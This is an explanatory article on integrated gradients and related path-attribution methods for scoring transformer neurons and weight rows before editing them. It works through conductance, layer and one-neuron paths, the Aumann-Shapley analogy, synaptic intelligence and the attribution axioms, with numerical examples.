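# Integrated gradients for scoring neurons and choosing which ones to edit

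## What integrated gradients computes, and what it means to edit a neuron

Integrated gradients divides a change in a neural network's output among the quantities that produced it. The method moves those quantities in small steps from a reference value, called the baseline, to their actual values, and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to explain a prediction in terms of the network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. Other researchers have since applied the same calculation to the hidden units between input and output. They use the scores to choose a few units to silence, amplify or rewrite, hoping to change one behaviour of a model without affecting the rest.

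### Inside a feed-forward layer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe this vector as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each block of the network adds to it the output of an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. At the end, the model converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

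The neurons sit in the feed-forward layers. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the original form of such a layer as

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where x is the vector at one position. The first linear layer, W₁ with its bias b₁, turns x into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The activation function max(0, ·), whose usual name is ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. (Some models use a smoother function, such as GELU.) The second linear layer, W₂ with b₂, brings the list back to the original length.

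Each number in the middle list is the activation of one neuron. Write hᵢ for the activation of neuron i and vᵢ for the i-th row of W₂. The layer's output is then

h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + … + b₂

and vᵢ is the neuron's value slot: the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to how active it is. Because every neuron contributes a separate term, an editor can take one term out of the sum or alter it without touching the others.

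The terms can mean something to a human reader. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one repeated pattern for every sampled neuron. One neuron in layer 13 responded to fragments that end in a time range. But these were the most extreme examples for each neuron, and on ordinary text a single neuron rarely determines the layer's output. A typical fragment activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the token the layer ranked highest was not the top token of any of its neurons.

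Many newer models use a gated layer with three matrices instead of two. In the SwiGLU version, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) traces through the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, two matrices each act on x, one result passes through an activation function, and the layer multiplies the two results entry by entry before applying the last matrix. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the common names for the three matrices: gate, up and down projection. A neuron is still one entry of the list just before the last matrix, but its activation now depends on two sets of incoming weights and can be positive or negative.

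It matters that the list comes from before the layer's last matrix, the down projection. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and needed about a hundred times fewer when they counted these entries than when they counted coordinates of the layer's output. They hypothesize that the activation function gives each entry its own role by acting on it separately, whereas nothing ties the output coordinates to separate roles.

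Some studies score weights instead of activations. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) works with neuron rows, the sets of weights that each produce one output dimension of a linear layer. (The paper stores the matrix the other way round from Shazeer's formula, so its rows are columns of W₁ above.) A result about neuron rows doesn't automatically apply to neurons. In a gate or up projection, each row feeds exactly one neuron, but in a down projection, each row gathers one coordinate of the layer's output from all the neurons. Attention layers also have neuron rows, but they have no neurons in the sense used here.

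### Where a plain gradient misleads

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one quantity changes and everything else stays fixed. If raising a neuron's activation by 0.01 raises the probability of an answer by 0.002, the gradient is about 0.2. Gradients are quick to compute, since training software calculates them for every weight and activation in a single backward pass. In a linear model, the gradient for a variable is its coefficient, and the coefficient times the variable's value is exactly what the variable contributes to the output, so the obvious first score for a neuron is its gradient times its activation.

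That attempt fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues show it with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the input rises from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x should get all the credit because nothing else changed. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives x no credit. The same problem occurs when a language model already gives an answer a probability near 1. The probability can hardly rise further, so the neurons that raised it can have gradients close to zero.

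The gradient is correct here, since moving x from 2 to 1.9 leaves the output unchanged. But it describes only the effect of a small change from the current value of x, while assigning credit means accounting for the whole change from the baseline.

### The formula

Integrated gradients covers that distance. For a function F of several variables, with baseline x′ and actual value x, the score of variable i is

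IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the variables move along a straight line, called the path, from their baseline values to their actual values. At each point on the path, ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for variable i. The integral is the average of these gradients, and the factor in front is the total change in variable i along the path.

For the function above, the point on the path at α is 2α. The gradient is 1 in the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 in the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full rise in F. In general, the scores of all the variables add up to the total change in F, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients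 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. The estimate approaches 1 as the number of points grows.

To score a neuron, put its activation in place of the input and choose a target function, the number whose change is to be divided. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, took the probability of the correct answer to a fill-in-the-blank prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They slid one neuron at a time from 0 to the activation āᵢ that it has on that prompt:

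Score of neuron i = āᵢ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αāᵢ) / ∂hᵢ] dα

Here P(αāᵢ) is the probability of the correct answer with the neuron held at αāᵢ. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) uses the same sum with a general target F, often the summed log probabilities of the tokens in an answer. It keeps the sign of the score, which shows whether moving the neuron from 0 to its actual activation raised the target (positive) or lowered it (negative).

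### A rule for sharing costs

Economists had this formula long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients corresponds to Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, which grew out of a 1974 theory of games with a continuum of players. The survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988) recounts that Billera, Heath and Raanan first put the theory to practical use in 1978, to set telephone rates at Cornell University that divided the cost of the service among its users.

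Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, explain the rule with the example of a firm that produces a bundle of goods by starting from nothing and increasing all of them in fixed proportion. At every moment, the firm charges each good its current marginal cost, the cost of making a little more of it. The good's price is its average charge per unit once the bundle is complete. The price times the quantity is the integrated gradients score with a baseline of zero.

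One of their examples has two depots with 20 units each and two customers who want 20 units each. Delivering to the two customers costs 10 and 15 per unit from the first depot, and 1,000 and 1,500 from the second. The cheapest plan costs 20,300. If each customer pays the marginal cost at the finished plan, 1,000 and 1,005 per unit, the carrier collects 40,100, nearly double what it spent. If both orders instead grow together from zero, the marginal costs are 10 and 15 until the first depot runs out halfway along, and 1,000 and 1,005 after that. Charging the averages, 505 and 510 per unit, collects exactly 20,300. The gradient at the end point gives a total that is far too high in this example and far too low in the f(x) example, and averaging the gradient along the path corrects both.

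### Ways to edit a neuron

Scoring neurons does not change the model. Once we have used the scores to choose some neurons or neuron rows, we can edit them in a few basic ways.

| Edit | Effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Set a neuron's activation to 0 | The neuron's term drops out of the layer's output | A hook at run time; the stored weights stay as they were |
| Multiply a neuron's activation by a factor | The neuron's term shrinks or grows | A hook at run time; the stored weights stay as they were |
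| Set a neuron row and its bias to 0 | One output dimension of a linear layer goes silent | One change to the weights, which leaves a changed model |
| Set a value slot to 0 | The neuron can be active but adds nothing | One change to the weights, which leaves a changed model |
| Add a vector to a value slot | The neuron pushes the residual stream in a new direction when it is active | One change to the weights, which leaves a changed model |
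| Fine-tune only the selected weights | Training adjusts those weights and leaves the others fixed | Training data and further training, which leave a changed model |

A hook is a function that runs whenever a part of the network has computed its output, and that can replace that output. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, registering a hook returns a handle for removing it (*torch.nn.modules.module.register module forward hook*). This makes hooks convenient for experiments like those of Dai and colleagues, who set activations to 0 or doubled them without changing any weights. But the edit exists only where the hook runs, so anyone who loads the model without the hook gets the old behaviour.

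Changes to the weights are saved with the model. Eswar and colleagues zero neuron rows partly because the result is an ordinary saved model that needs no hook or further training. To alter a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's vector from a value slot and added a multiple of the new answer's vector.

Several of these edits are equivalent. Holding an activation at 0 on every text has the same effect as zeroing the value slot, because the term hᵢvᵢ is 0 either way. Doubling the activation everywhere is the same as doubling the value slot. Zeroing the neuron's row in the first linear layer also silences it if the bias is zeroed too; otherwise, the neuron could have the same nonzero activation on every text. The hook is therefore needed only when the edit should depend on the prompt or the position, or when someone wants to be able to switch it off.

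### From score to edit

Choosing and editing neurons takes four steps: scoring the neurons or neuron rows on a set of prompts, selecting some of them (for instance, the highest-scoring few), editing those, and testing whether the intended behaviour changed and whether anything else did. Integrated gradients does only the first step, and any other rule that ranks neurons or neuron rows could be used instead, even one that ranks them by the average size of their weights. Eswar and colleagues observe that pruning, circuit analysis and safety editing all rely on the assumption that the ranking picks out the parts that matter causally, and that researchers rarely test this directly.

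A high score may not predict a useful edit, even when the scores divide credit fairly. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the variable x gets all the credit at x = 2, a score of 1. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, which matches the score, but halving or doubling x changes nothing. Real edits are even harder to predict from scores, since they usually change several neurons at once and have to work on prompts that weren't used in the scoring. Only an experiment on the edited model can show whether an edit is useful.

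## Scoring neurons and weights: which path to integrate along

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for inputs such as pixels, which can take any value independently of one another. But the network's input determines a hidden neuron's activation, so to define a path we have to choose whether to vary the input and let the activations follow, vary all the activations in a layer together, or vary one activation while holding the others fixed. Researchers call all three calculations "integrated gradients", although they can give the same neuron very different scores.

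A tiny network shows the difference. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, with activations h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and its output is the product F = h₁h₂. As the input rises from a baseline of 0 to 1, both activations and the output also rise from 0 to 1. The gradient for each neuron is the other neuron's activation, so ∂F/∂h₁ = h₂ and ∂F/∂h₂ = h₁. Products like this occur in real models with gated feed-forward layers.

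### Conductance: moving the input

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, kept the original path, on which the input moves in a straight line, and worked out how much of each input's score passes through a given neuron. Suppose that everything the input contributes has to pass through one hidden layer with activations h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The chain rule then splits the gradient for input i into one term per neuron:

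∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Putting one of these terms into the integrated gradients formula gives the conductance of neuron j for input i:

Condᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

Both derivatives are taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The total conductance of neuron j, Condⱼ, is the sum of Condᵢⱼ over all inputs i. Conductance also satisfies completeness. For each input, the terms for all the neurons add up to that input's score, and the input scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the total conductances do too.

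The version for separate inputs is useful because it connects a neuron to a part of the input. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, added up the terms for one patch of a photograph of two traffic lights. They then silenced the 1% of neurons in a convolutional layer that scored highest for that patch. The classifier's confidence stayed high (0.981 before and 0.996 after), but the input-level scores moved from the traffic light on the right to the one on the left.

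Computing conductance directly from its definition is slow because it requires ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of neuron and input. With 50,000 neurons and 150,000 input values, that is 7.5 billion derivatives at every point on the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add their own gradient operators to TensorFlow, a library for neural networks, and found that the calculation didn't scale well.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the problem with a short proof. On a straight line, every input moves at a constant rate, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the same as dxᵢ/dα. Substitute this into the total conductance and move the sum over inputs inside the integral:

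Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) × [Σᵢ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα)] dα

By the chain rule, the expression in square brackets is dhⱼ/dα, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the input moves. That leaves

Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα

The inputs have dropped out. Conductance is gradient times step, summed along a path through the layer's activations, and the path is the curve that the activations trace while the input moves in a straight line. To approximate it, take n equal steps from the baseline input to the actual input, and call the input after k steps x⁽ᵏ⁾. Then

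Condⱼ ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂hⱼ at x⁽ᵏ⁾) × [hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)]

with k running from 1 to n. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass produces the gradients for all layers, so n steps are enough to score every neuron in the network.

In the small example, neuron h₁ rises at a constant rate and its gradient is h₂ = α², so its conductance is ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3. Neuron h₂ rises at the rate 2α and its gradient is h₁ = α, so its conductance is ∫₀¹ 2α² dα = 2/3. h₂ gets more credit because it rises mostly late in the path, when h₁ is already large. The approximation gives 0.47 for h₁ and 0.78 for h₂ with four steps, and 0.338 and 0.672 with a hundred.

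The method still takes longer than a single backward pass. On a small model that classifies handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that it took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. DeepLIFT, an older method that compares activations with a reference and needs no integral, took about 15 seconds. They noted that better batching would speed up their implementation.

The factor dhⱼ/dα matters as much as the gradient. An earlier measure, internal influence, averages ∂F/∂hⱼ along the same path but omits this factor, which can give a neuron's score the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a neuron that computes h = −x, with output F = h. Raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1, so the conductance is −1, but the average gradient is +1.

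But the activations can follow an odd curve. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an early account of the saturation problem, reports measurements on Inception, an image classifier, as images were scaled up from black. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 neurons, the activation vector had almost reached its final direction by α = 0.6. Much of the movement that conductance counts in such a layer therefore happens while the image is still dark. Lundstrom and colleagues add that the curve need not be monotone, so an activation can rise and then fall along the way.

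As a result, someone who chooses neurons to edit by the size of their conductance could pick one that is inactive on the prompt that produced the score. For example, suppose a neuron has activation h = 4x(1 − x) and the output is F = hx. At x = 1 the neuron is inactive, so setting it to 0 changes nothing. Its conductance is still ∫₀¹ α(4 − 8α) dα = −2/3, because it is active in the middle of the path and the fall in its activation counts for more than the rise.

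Transformers also weaken the completeness property, because the residual stream carries information past every feed-forward layer. The conductances of one layer's neurons therefore add up only to the part of the change that passes through those neurons. Adding the scores of different layers doesn't give the total either, since an effect that passes through a neuron in layer 5 and then another in layer 9 is counted in both layers.

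The name Neuron Integrated Gradients is also used for two different methods. Shrikumar and colleagues use it for their version of conductance. The *Neuron Attribution* page in the documentation for Captum, a PyTorch attribution library, uses it for a method that divides a neuron's own activation among the inputs. In the small example, that method gives x a score of 1 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, regardless of what the network does with them afterwards. Captum's NeuronConductance does calculate conductance, but it returns a separate value for each input, and the user has to add these up to get the neuron's total.

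### Scaling a whole layer

The layer path leaves the input alone. It takes the activations that the layer has on the actual input, written h̄, and a set of baseline activations h′, and moves all of them together along a straight line:

Layerⱼ = (h̄ⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(h′ + α(h̄ − h′)) / ∂hⱼ] dα

This is the original formula with a hidden layer in place of the input. The essay *Interpretability* uses this kind of formula to measure how strongly the features in one layer influence those in another.

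In the small example, h₁ and h₂ both equal α along this path, so each neuron scores ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2. The scores are now equal because F is symmetric in h₁ and h₂ and the path no longer depends on how x produced them. However, the layer path includes activations that no input would produce. Halfway along it, the activations are (1/2, 1/2), whereas the input x = 1/2 would give (1/2, 1/4).

Completeness holds here too, but the layer's scores now add up to F with the layer at its actual activations minus F with the whole layer at baseline. In a transformer with a baseline of zero, this is the effect of setting all the neurons in one feed-forward layer to zero while the rest of the residual stream still gets through. Each layer needs its own set of passes, so scoring 12 layers with 20 steps each takes 240 forward and backward passes, compared with 20 for conductance.

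### Moving one neuron

On the one-neuron path, only neuron j moves, from h′ⱼ to h̄ⱼ. The other neurons in its layer keep their actual values, and later layers respond to the change. Write F(a) for the output when neuron j has the value a. The score is

Oneⱼ = (h̄ⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ F′(h′ⱼ + α(h̄ⱼ − h′ⱼ)) dα

where F′ is the derivative of F with respect to a. This is an integral of a derivative over a single variable, so the fundamental theorem of calculus gives its value immediately:

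Oneⱼ = F(h̄ⱼ) − F(h′ⱼ)

The right-hand side is the output of the unedited network minus its output with neuron j at the baseline, which is exactly what we measure when we ablate the neuron. Computing the integral numerically therefore approximates a number that one forward pass on the edited network would give exactly. With 20 steps, the approximation takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes for every neuron.

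In the small example, setting either neuron to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so each neuron scores 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the output.

| Path | What moves | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input; the activations follow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Layer path | All activations in the layer, in proportion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One-neuron path | One activation; the others in the layer stay fixed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

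One-neuron scores can also add up to less than the total effect. If F = min(h₁ + h₂, 1) and both activations are 1, either neuron alone is enough to keep the output at 1. Ablating one has no effect, so both get a score of 0, and a search based on single ablations would miss the pair. Ablating both takes the output to 0, and the layer path gives each neuron a score of 1/2.

These differences follow from what each path is for. Conductance and the layer path divide a total among neurons, so they have to settle how to share the effect of neurons that work together. The one-neuron path predicts a particular edit and divides nothing. An editor who already has a group of neurons in mind can combine the two aims by scaling that group together while the others stay at their actual values. The group's scores then add up to the effect of ablating the whole group. (It is still quicker to ablate the group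 once if the total is all that matters.)

The starting point of the path also has to match the edit. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested this in flyvis, a model of fruit-fly motion vision whose connections follow the mapped wiring of the fly's visual system. Dhawan replaced the signal carried by each of the model's 604 connection types, one type at a time, with its average over a separate set of film clips, and compared the measured effects with a quick gradient score. The score's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.872 when it used the same average as its reference, but only 0.126 when it used zero. The score with the zero reference still separated strong connections from weak ones well, with an AUROC of 0.933 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.970 for the matched score. A poorly matched path may be good enough for finding the strongest candidates, but not for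 predicting the size of each effect.

Descriptions of a method often leave the path unclear. *Truth Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons behind a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones, describes a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, but explains the score in terms of gradually shifting the neuron's own activation. These are different procedures unless the activation moves in proportion to the input. Mixing them can break completeness. In the small example, averaging each neuron's gradient along the input path and multiplying it by that neuron's total change gives scores of 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6 instead of 1.

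### The knowledge-neurons formula and its code

The same doubt applies to the best-known use of integrated gradients on language-model neurons. Read literally, Dai and colleagues' formula from the previous section follows the one-neuron path, so a knowledge neuron's score is the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to 0. But the formula for code that scales the whole layer would differ by only one symbol, which would stand for the layer's full list of activations instead of a single activation.

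The reported running time makes the literal reading hard to believe. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps to score neurons at the position of the missing word in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons, or 36,864 in all. The one-neuron path scales one neuron at a time, so each neuron needs its own 20 forward and backward passes. That would take 737,280 passes for one prompt and about 6.6 million for nine. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which would require about 500,000 passes per second. That is implausibly fast for a model of this size, even on several of the V100 graphics processors they used. Scaling a whole layer at a time would take only 2,160 passes for the nine prompts, or about 160 per second.

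The estimated runtime of an independent replication also suggests the layer path. The replication is an open-source package called *knowledge neurons*, which also extends the technique to GPT-style models. Its documentation uses 20 steps and gives an estimate of "a day or so" on a good graphics processor for the full dataset, which has 253,448 prompts in Dai and colleagues' version. Finishing in a day would require more than two million passes per second with the one-neuron path, and about 700 with the layer path.

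So both programs probably scale whole layers, although timing alone can't prove it. Running the code on a single prompt would settle it. If the program follows the layer path, the scores in a layer will add up to the drop in probability when the whole layer is set to 0 at that position, apart from numerical error. If it follows the one-neuron path, each score will match the drop from ablating that neuron alone.

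Whether the code scales the layer affects how to read the scores. It doesn't affect the results of Dai and colleagues' later edits, which they measured directly. If the code does scale the layer, a high score means that the neuron gets a large share of the layer's joint effect. Ablating that neuron alone could do much more than the score suggests, as in the product h₁h₂, or much less, as in min(h₁ + h₂, 1).

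### From neurons to rows of weights

Weights can take the place of activations in all of this. A linear layer computes yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ at every token position, and row i of W is one neuron row. For the gate projection of a feed-forward layer, yᵢ is a pre-activation, the number that goes into the activation function. Write gᵢ for the gradient ∂F/∂yᵢ at one position. Since the same weight acts at every position, its gradient is a sum over positions:

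∂F/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σ gᵢxⱼ

Multiply this by the weight and add up the results over the row. The weighted inputs recombine into the row's output without its bias:

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(∂F/∂Wᵢⱼ) = Σ gᵢ(yᵢ − bᵢ)

The sum on the right runs over token positions. If we add the bias term bᵢ(∂F/∂bᵢ), the right-hand side becomes Σ gᵢyᵢ. So weight times gradient, summed over a neuron's row and its bias, equals pre-activation times gradient, summed over positions.

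A row with weights 2 and −1, inputs 3 and 4, no bias, and a single position has a pre-activation of 6 − 4 = 2. If the pre-activation's gradient is 0.5, the weights' gradients are 1.5 and 2. Weight times gradient is then 3 and −2, which sum to 1, the same as pre-activation times gradient (2 × 0.5). This equality depends on keeping the signs. A selector that takes absolute values before adding would score this row 5.

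The identity also holds for the integral as long as the row's input stays fixed. The input stays fixed when we scale one row and its bias from 0 to their actual values, because it comes from earlier layers. The row's pre-activations then grow in proportion at all positions, and the integrated score is the full network's output minus its output with that row zeroed. A row therefore behaves like a neuron on the one-neuron path, except that its score covers every token position at once. Eswar and colleagues also zero rows, but many at once.

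The overcounting from the small example also occurs in gated layers. A gated neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one computed from its row in the gate projection and the other from its row in the up projection. If the layer has no biases and uses the common activation function SiLU, which is 0 at 0, zeroing either row makes the activation 0. Each row's score is then the neuron's full ablation effect, so the two scores add up to twice that effect.

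Eswar and colleagues describe one of their selectors as "16-step integrated gradients", a label that could refer to several paths. The program could scale one row, one matrix or every weight in the network. Scaling every weight also changes the inputs to each row, so the result is no longer the effect of zeroing one row.

### Scaling every weight at once

Moving all the weights from zero to their actual values looks like the natural counterpart of the original method, with the network's weights in place of its inputs. For a simple kind of network, though, it gives an empty answer to the question of which layer matters. Consider a network with L layers, ReLU activations and no biases:

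F = W_L ReLU(W_{L−1} … ReLU(W₁x))

For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so multiplying the weights of one layer by α multiplies the output by α. If we multiply the weights of all L layers by α, the output becomes α^L F.

A quantity that grows in proportion to one layer's weights equals the sum of weight times gradient over that layer. At the point α on the path, the weights are αW and the output is α^L F, so for each layer

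Σ αW(∂F/∂W) = α^L F

Dividing by α gives Σ W(∂F/∂W) = α^(L−1) F, and the layer's total score is the integral of this along the path. The integral of α^(L−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/L, so every layer gets a total of F/L.

In a two-layer network with one weight per layer, let w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0.1 and x = 1, so that F = w₁w₂x = 0.3. The score of w₁ is 3 × ∫₀¹ 0.1α dα = 0.15, and the score of w₂ is 0.1 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 0.15. The scores add up to the output, as completeness requires, but they would be equal whatever the weights were.

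The integral doesn't help within a layer either. Scaling the weights by a positive factor α never switches a ReLU on or off, so it only multiplies each weight's gradient by α^(L−1). The integrated score of every weight is therefore its ordinary weight times gradient, divided by L, and one backward pass gives the same ranking as a hundred integration steps.

Layer width can also bias a ranking that pools rows from all layers. If one layer has four times as many rows as another and both have the same total score, the average row in the wider layer scores a quarter as much. The ranking will then tend to favour rows in the narrower layer, even if they are no more useful.

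Scaling one layer while the others stay fixed doesn't solve the problem. This network is a plain chain of layers, so zeroing any one of them takes the output to 0. Each layer therefore scores the full output F, and the scores of all L layers sum to LF.

Transformers don't fit these assumptions exactly because they have residual connections, attention and normalisation steps, so their layers need not get equal totals. But the totals depend on how the output responds to the scale of the weights, which isn't the same as importance. For example, if a layer's output goes straight into a normalisation step that removes its overall scale, multiplying that layer's weights by any positive number leaves F unchanged. The layer's total is then 0, however much the network depends on it.

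### Following the weights through training

Every path so far has been a choice made after training. The weights also travelled a real path, from their initial values to their final ones. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, integrate along that path, with the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) as the target function. When training changes weight k by a small amount δₖ, the loss changes by about Σₖ gₖδₖ, where gₖ is the loss gradient for that weight. Adding up each weight's part over the whole of training gives its score:

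ωₖ = −∫ gₖ(t)θ′ₖ(t) dt

Here θₖ(t) is the value of the weight at time t, and θ′ₖ(t) is its rate of change. The minus sign makes the score positive when changes in the weight lowered the loss. The scores of all weights add up to the total fall in the loss, so completeness holds, with the initial weights as the baseline.

The calculation adds little work if it runs during training, which computes the gradients and updates anyway. At each step, the program multiplies each weight's gradient by its update and adds the result to a running total. With plain gradient descent, the update is −ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. A weight's score is then the sum of its squared updates divided by η, as the review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out. In practice, training estimates the gradient from small batches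 of data, and Zenke and colleagues note that the noise in these estimates typically makes the scores too high.

They use the scores to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns a new task. After each task ν, the method divides a weight's score by the square of the distance that the weight moved, Δₖ, and adds up the results over all tasks so far:

Ωₖ = Σ_ν ωₖ / (Δₖ² + ξ)

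The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. During the next task, training minimises the new loss plus a penalty, c Σₖ Ωₖ(θ̃ₖ − θₖ)², where θ̃ₖ is the weight's value at the end of the previous task and c sets the penalty's strength. Changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks adds a larger penalty, so training on the new task mostly changes the others.

Dividing by Δₖ² converts a weight's credit for lowering the loss into a measure of how strongly to protect it. Suppose two weights each lowered the loss by 2, one by moving a distance of 1 and the other by moving a distance of 2. They get the same credit, but (ignoring ξ) their importances are 2 and 0.5. If the loss is quadratic in each weight, with its minimum at the final value, these are the amounts by which the loss rises when each weight is moved back by one unit. Zenke and colleagues prove more generally that, for quadratic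 losses, the normalised score, averaged over random starting points, is proportional to the curvature of the loss.

Researchers still use the method, with adjustments. The implementation in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) multiplies the gradient of one part of the training objective by the weight's actual change. Because the other parts of the objective and a limit on gradient size can also affect that change, a weight can get a negative score. The implementation replaces negative scores with zero so that a new task cannot weaken the protection a weight already has from earlier tasks.

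Synaptic intelligence identifies weights to protect, but an editor could use the same training trajectory to find weights to change. Replacing the loss with another function, such as the probability of a refusal, would divide the change in that function over training among the weights. Adding up the scores in a row would then give a score for the row. This requires a record of the training run, or at least a series of saved checkpoints, because many different trajectories could have led to the same final weights.

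## What the axioms guarantee about a neuron's score

Sundararajan and colleagues started from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have, and argued that these single out integrated gradients with its straight-line path. They used axioms because they had concluded that experiments couldn't settle which method is right. For example, if we alter the highest-scoring pixels of an image and the prediction barely changes, the scores may be wrong, or the network may be reacting oddly to an image unlike any in its training data. The argument from axioms is the main reason to regard the scores as a fair division of credit, but it concerns a network's inputs, and parts of it fail for hidden neurons.

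### The six axioms

Let F be the function that the network computes, x′ the baseline, x the actual values, and Aᵢ(F) the score of variable i.

- Sensitivity: if only one variable changes and the output changes too, that variable gets some credit. If xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(F) ≠ 0.
- Dummy: a variable that never affects the output gets no credit. If ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then Aᵢ(F) = 0.
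- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same outputs get the same scores. If F₁(x) = F₂(x) for every x, then Aᵢ(F₁) = Aᵢ(F₂).
- Linearity: the scores of a weighted sum are the weighted sums of the scores. Aᵢ(aF₁ + bF₂) = aAᵢ(F₁) + bAᵢ(F₂).
- Completeness: the scores add up to the change in the output. Σᵢ Aᵢ(F) = F(x) − F(x′).
- Symmetry: interchangeable variables get equal credit. If swapping variables i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F).

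We can apply these axioms to neurons by splitting the network at one layer, as Lundstrom and colleagues do, and writing F(x) = G(H(x)), where H maps the input to the layer's activations and G maps those activations to the output. On the layer path, which scales all the activations together, the neurons are the inputs of G, so the axioms hold with G in place of F. Conductance, which changes the network's input and so changes the activations indirectly, violates two of the axioms. The one-neuron path violates completeness.

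| Axiom | Layer path | Conductance | One-neuron path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
| Dummy | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Implementation invariance | Holds for a given layer | Holds for a given layer, if the activations also follow the same curve | Holds for a given layer |
| Linearity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Completeness | Holds for the layer's total effect | Holds for the part of the change that passes through the layer | Fails |
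| Symmetry | Holds | Can fail | Holds |

Conductance violates the symmetry axiom in the small network from the previous section, where h₁ = x, h₂ = x² and the output is h₁h₂. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the product, and both activations go from 0 to 1, yet h₁ has a conductance of 1/3 and h₂ has 2/3.

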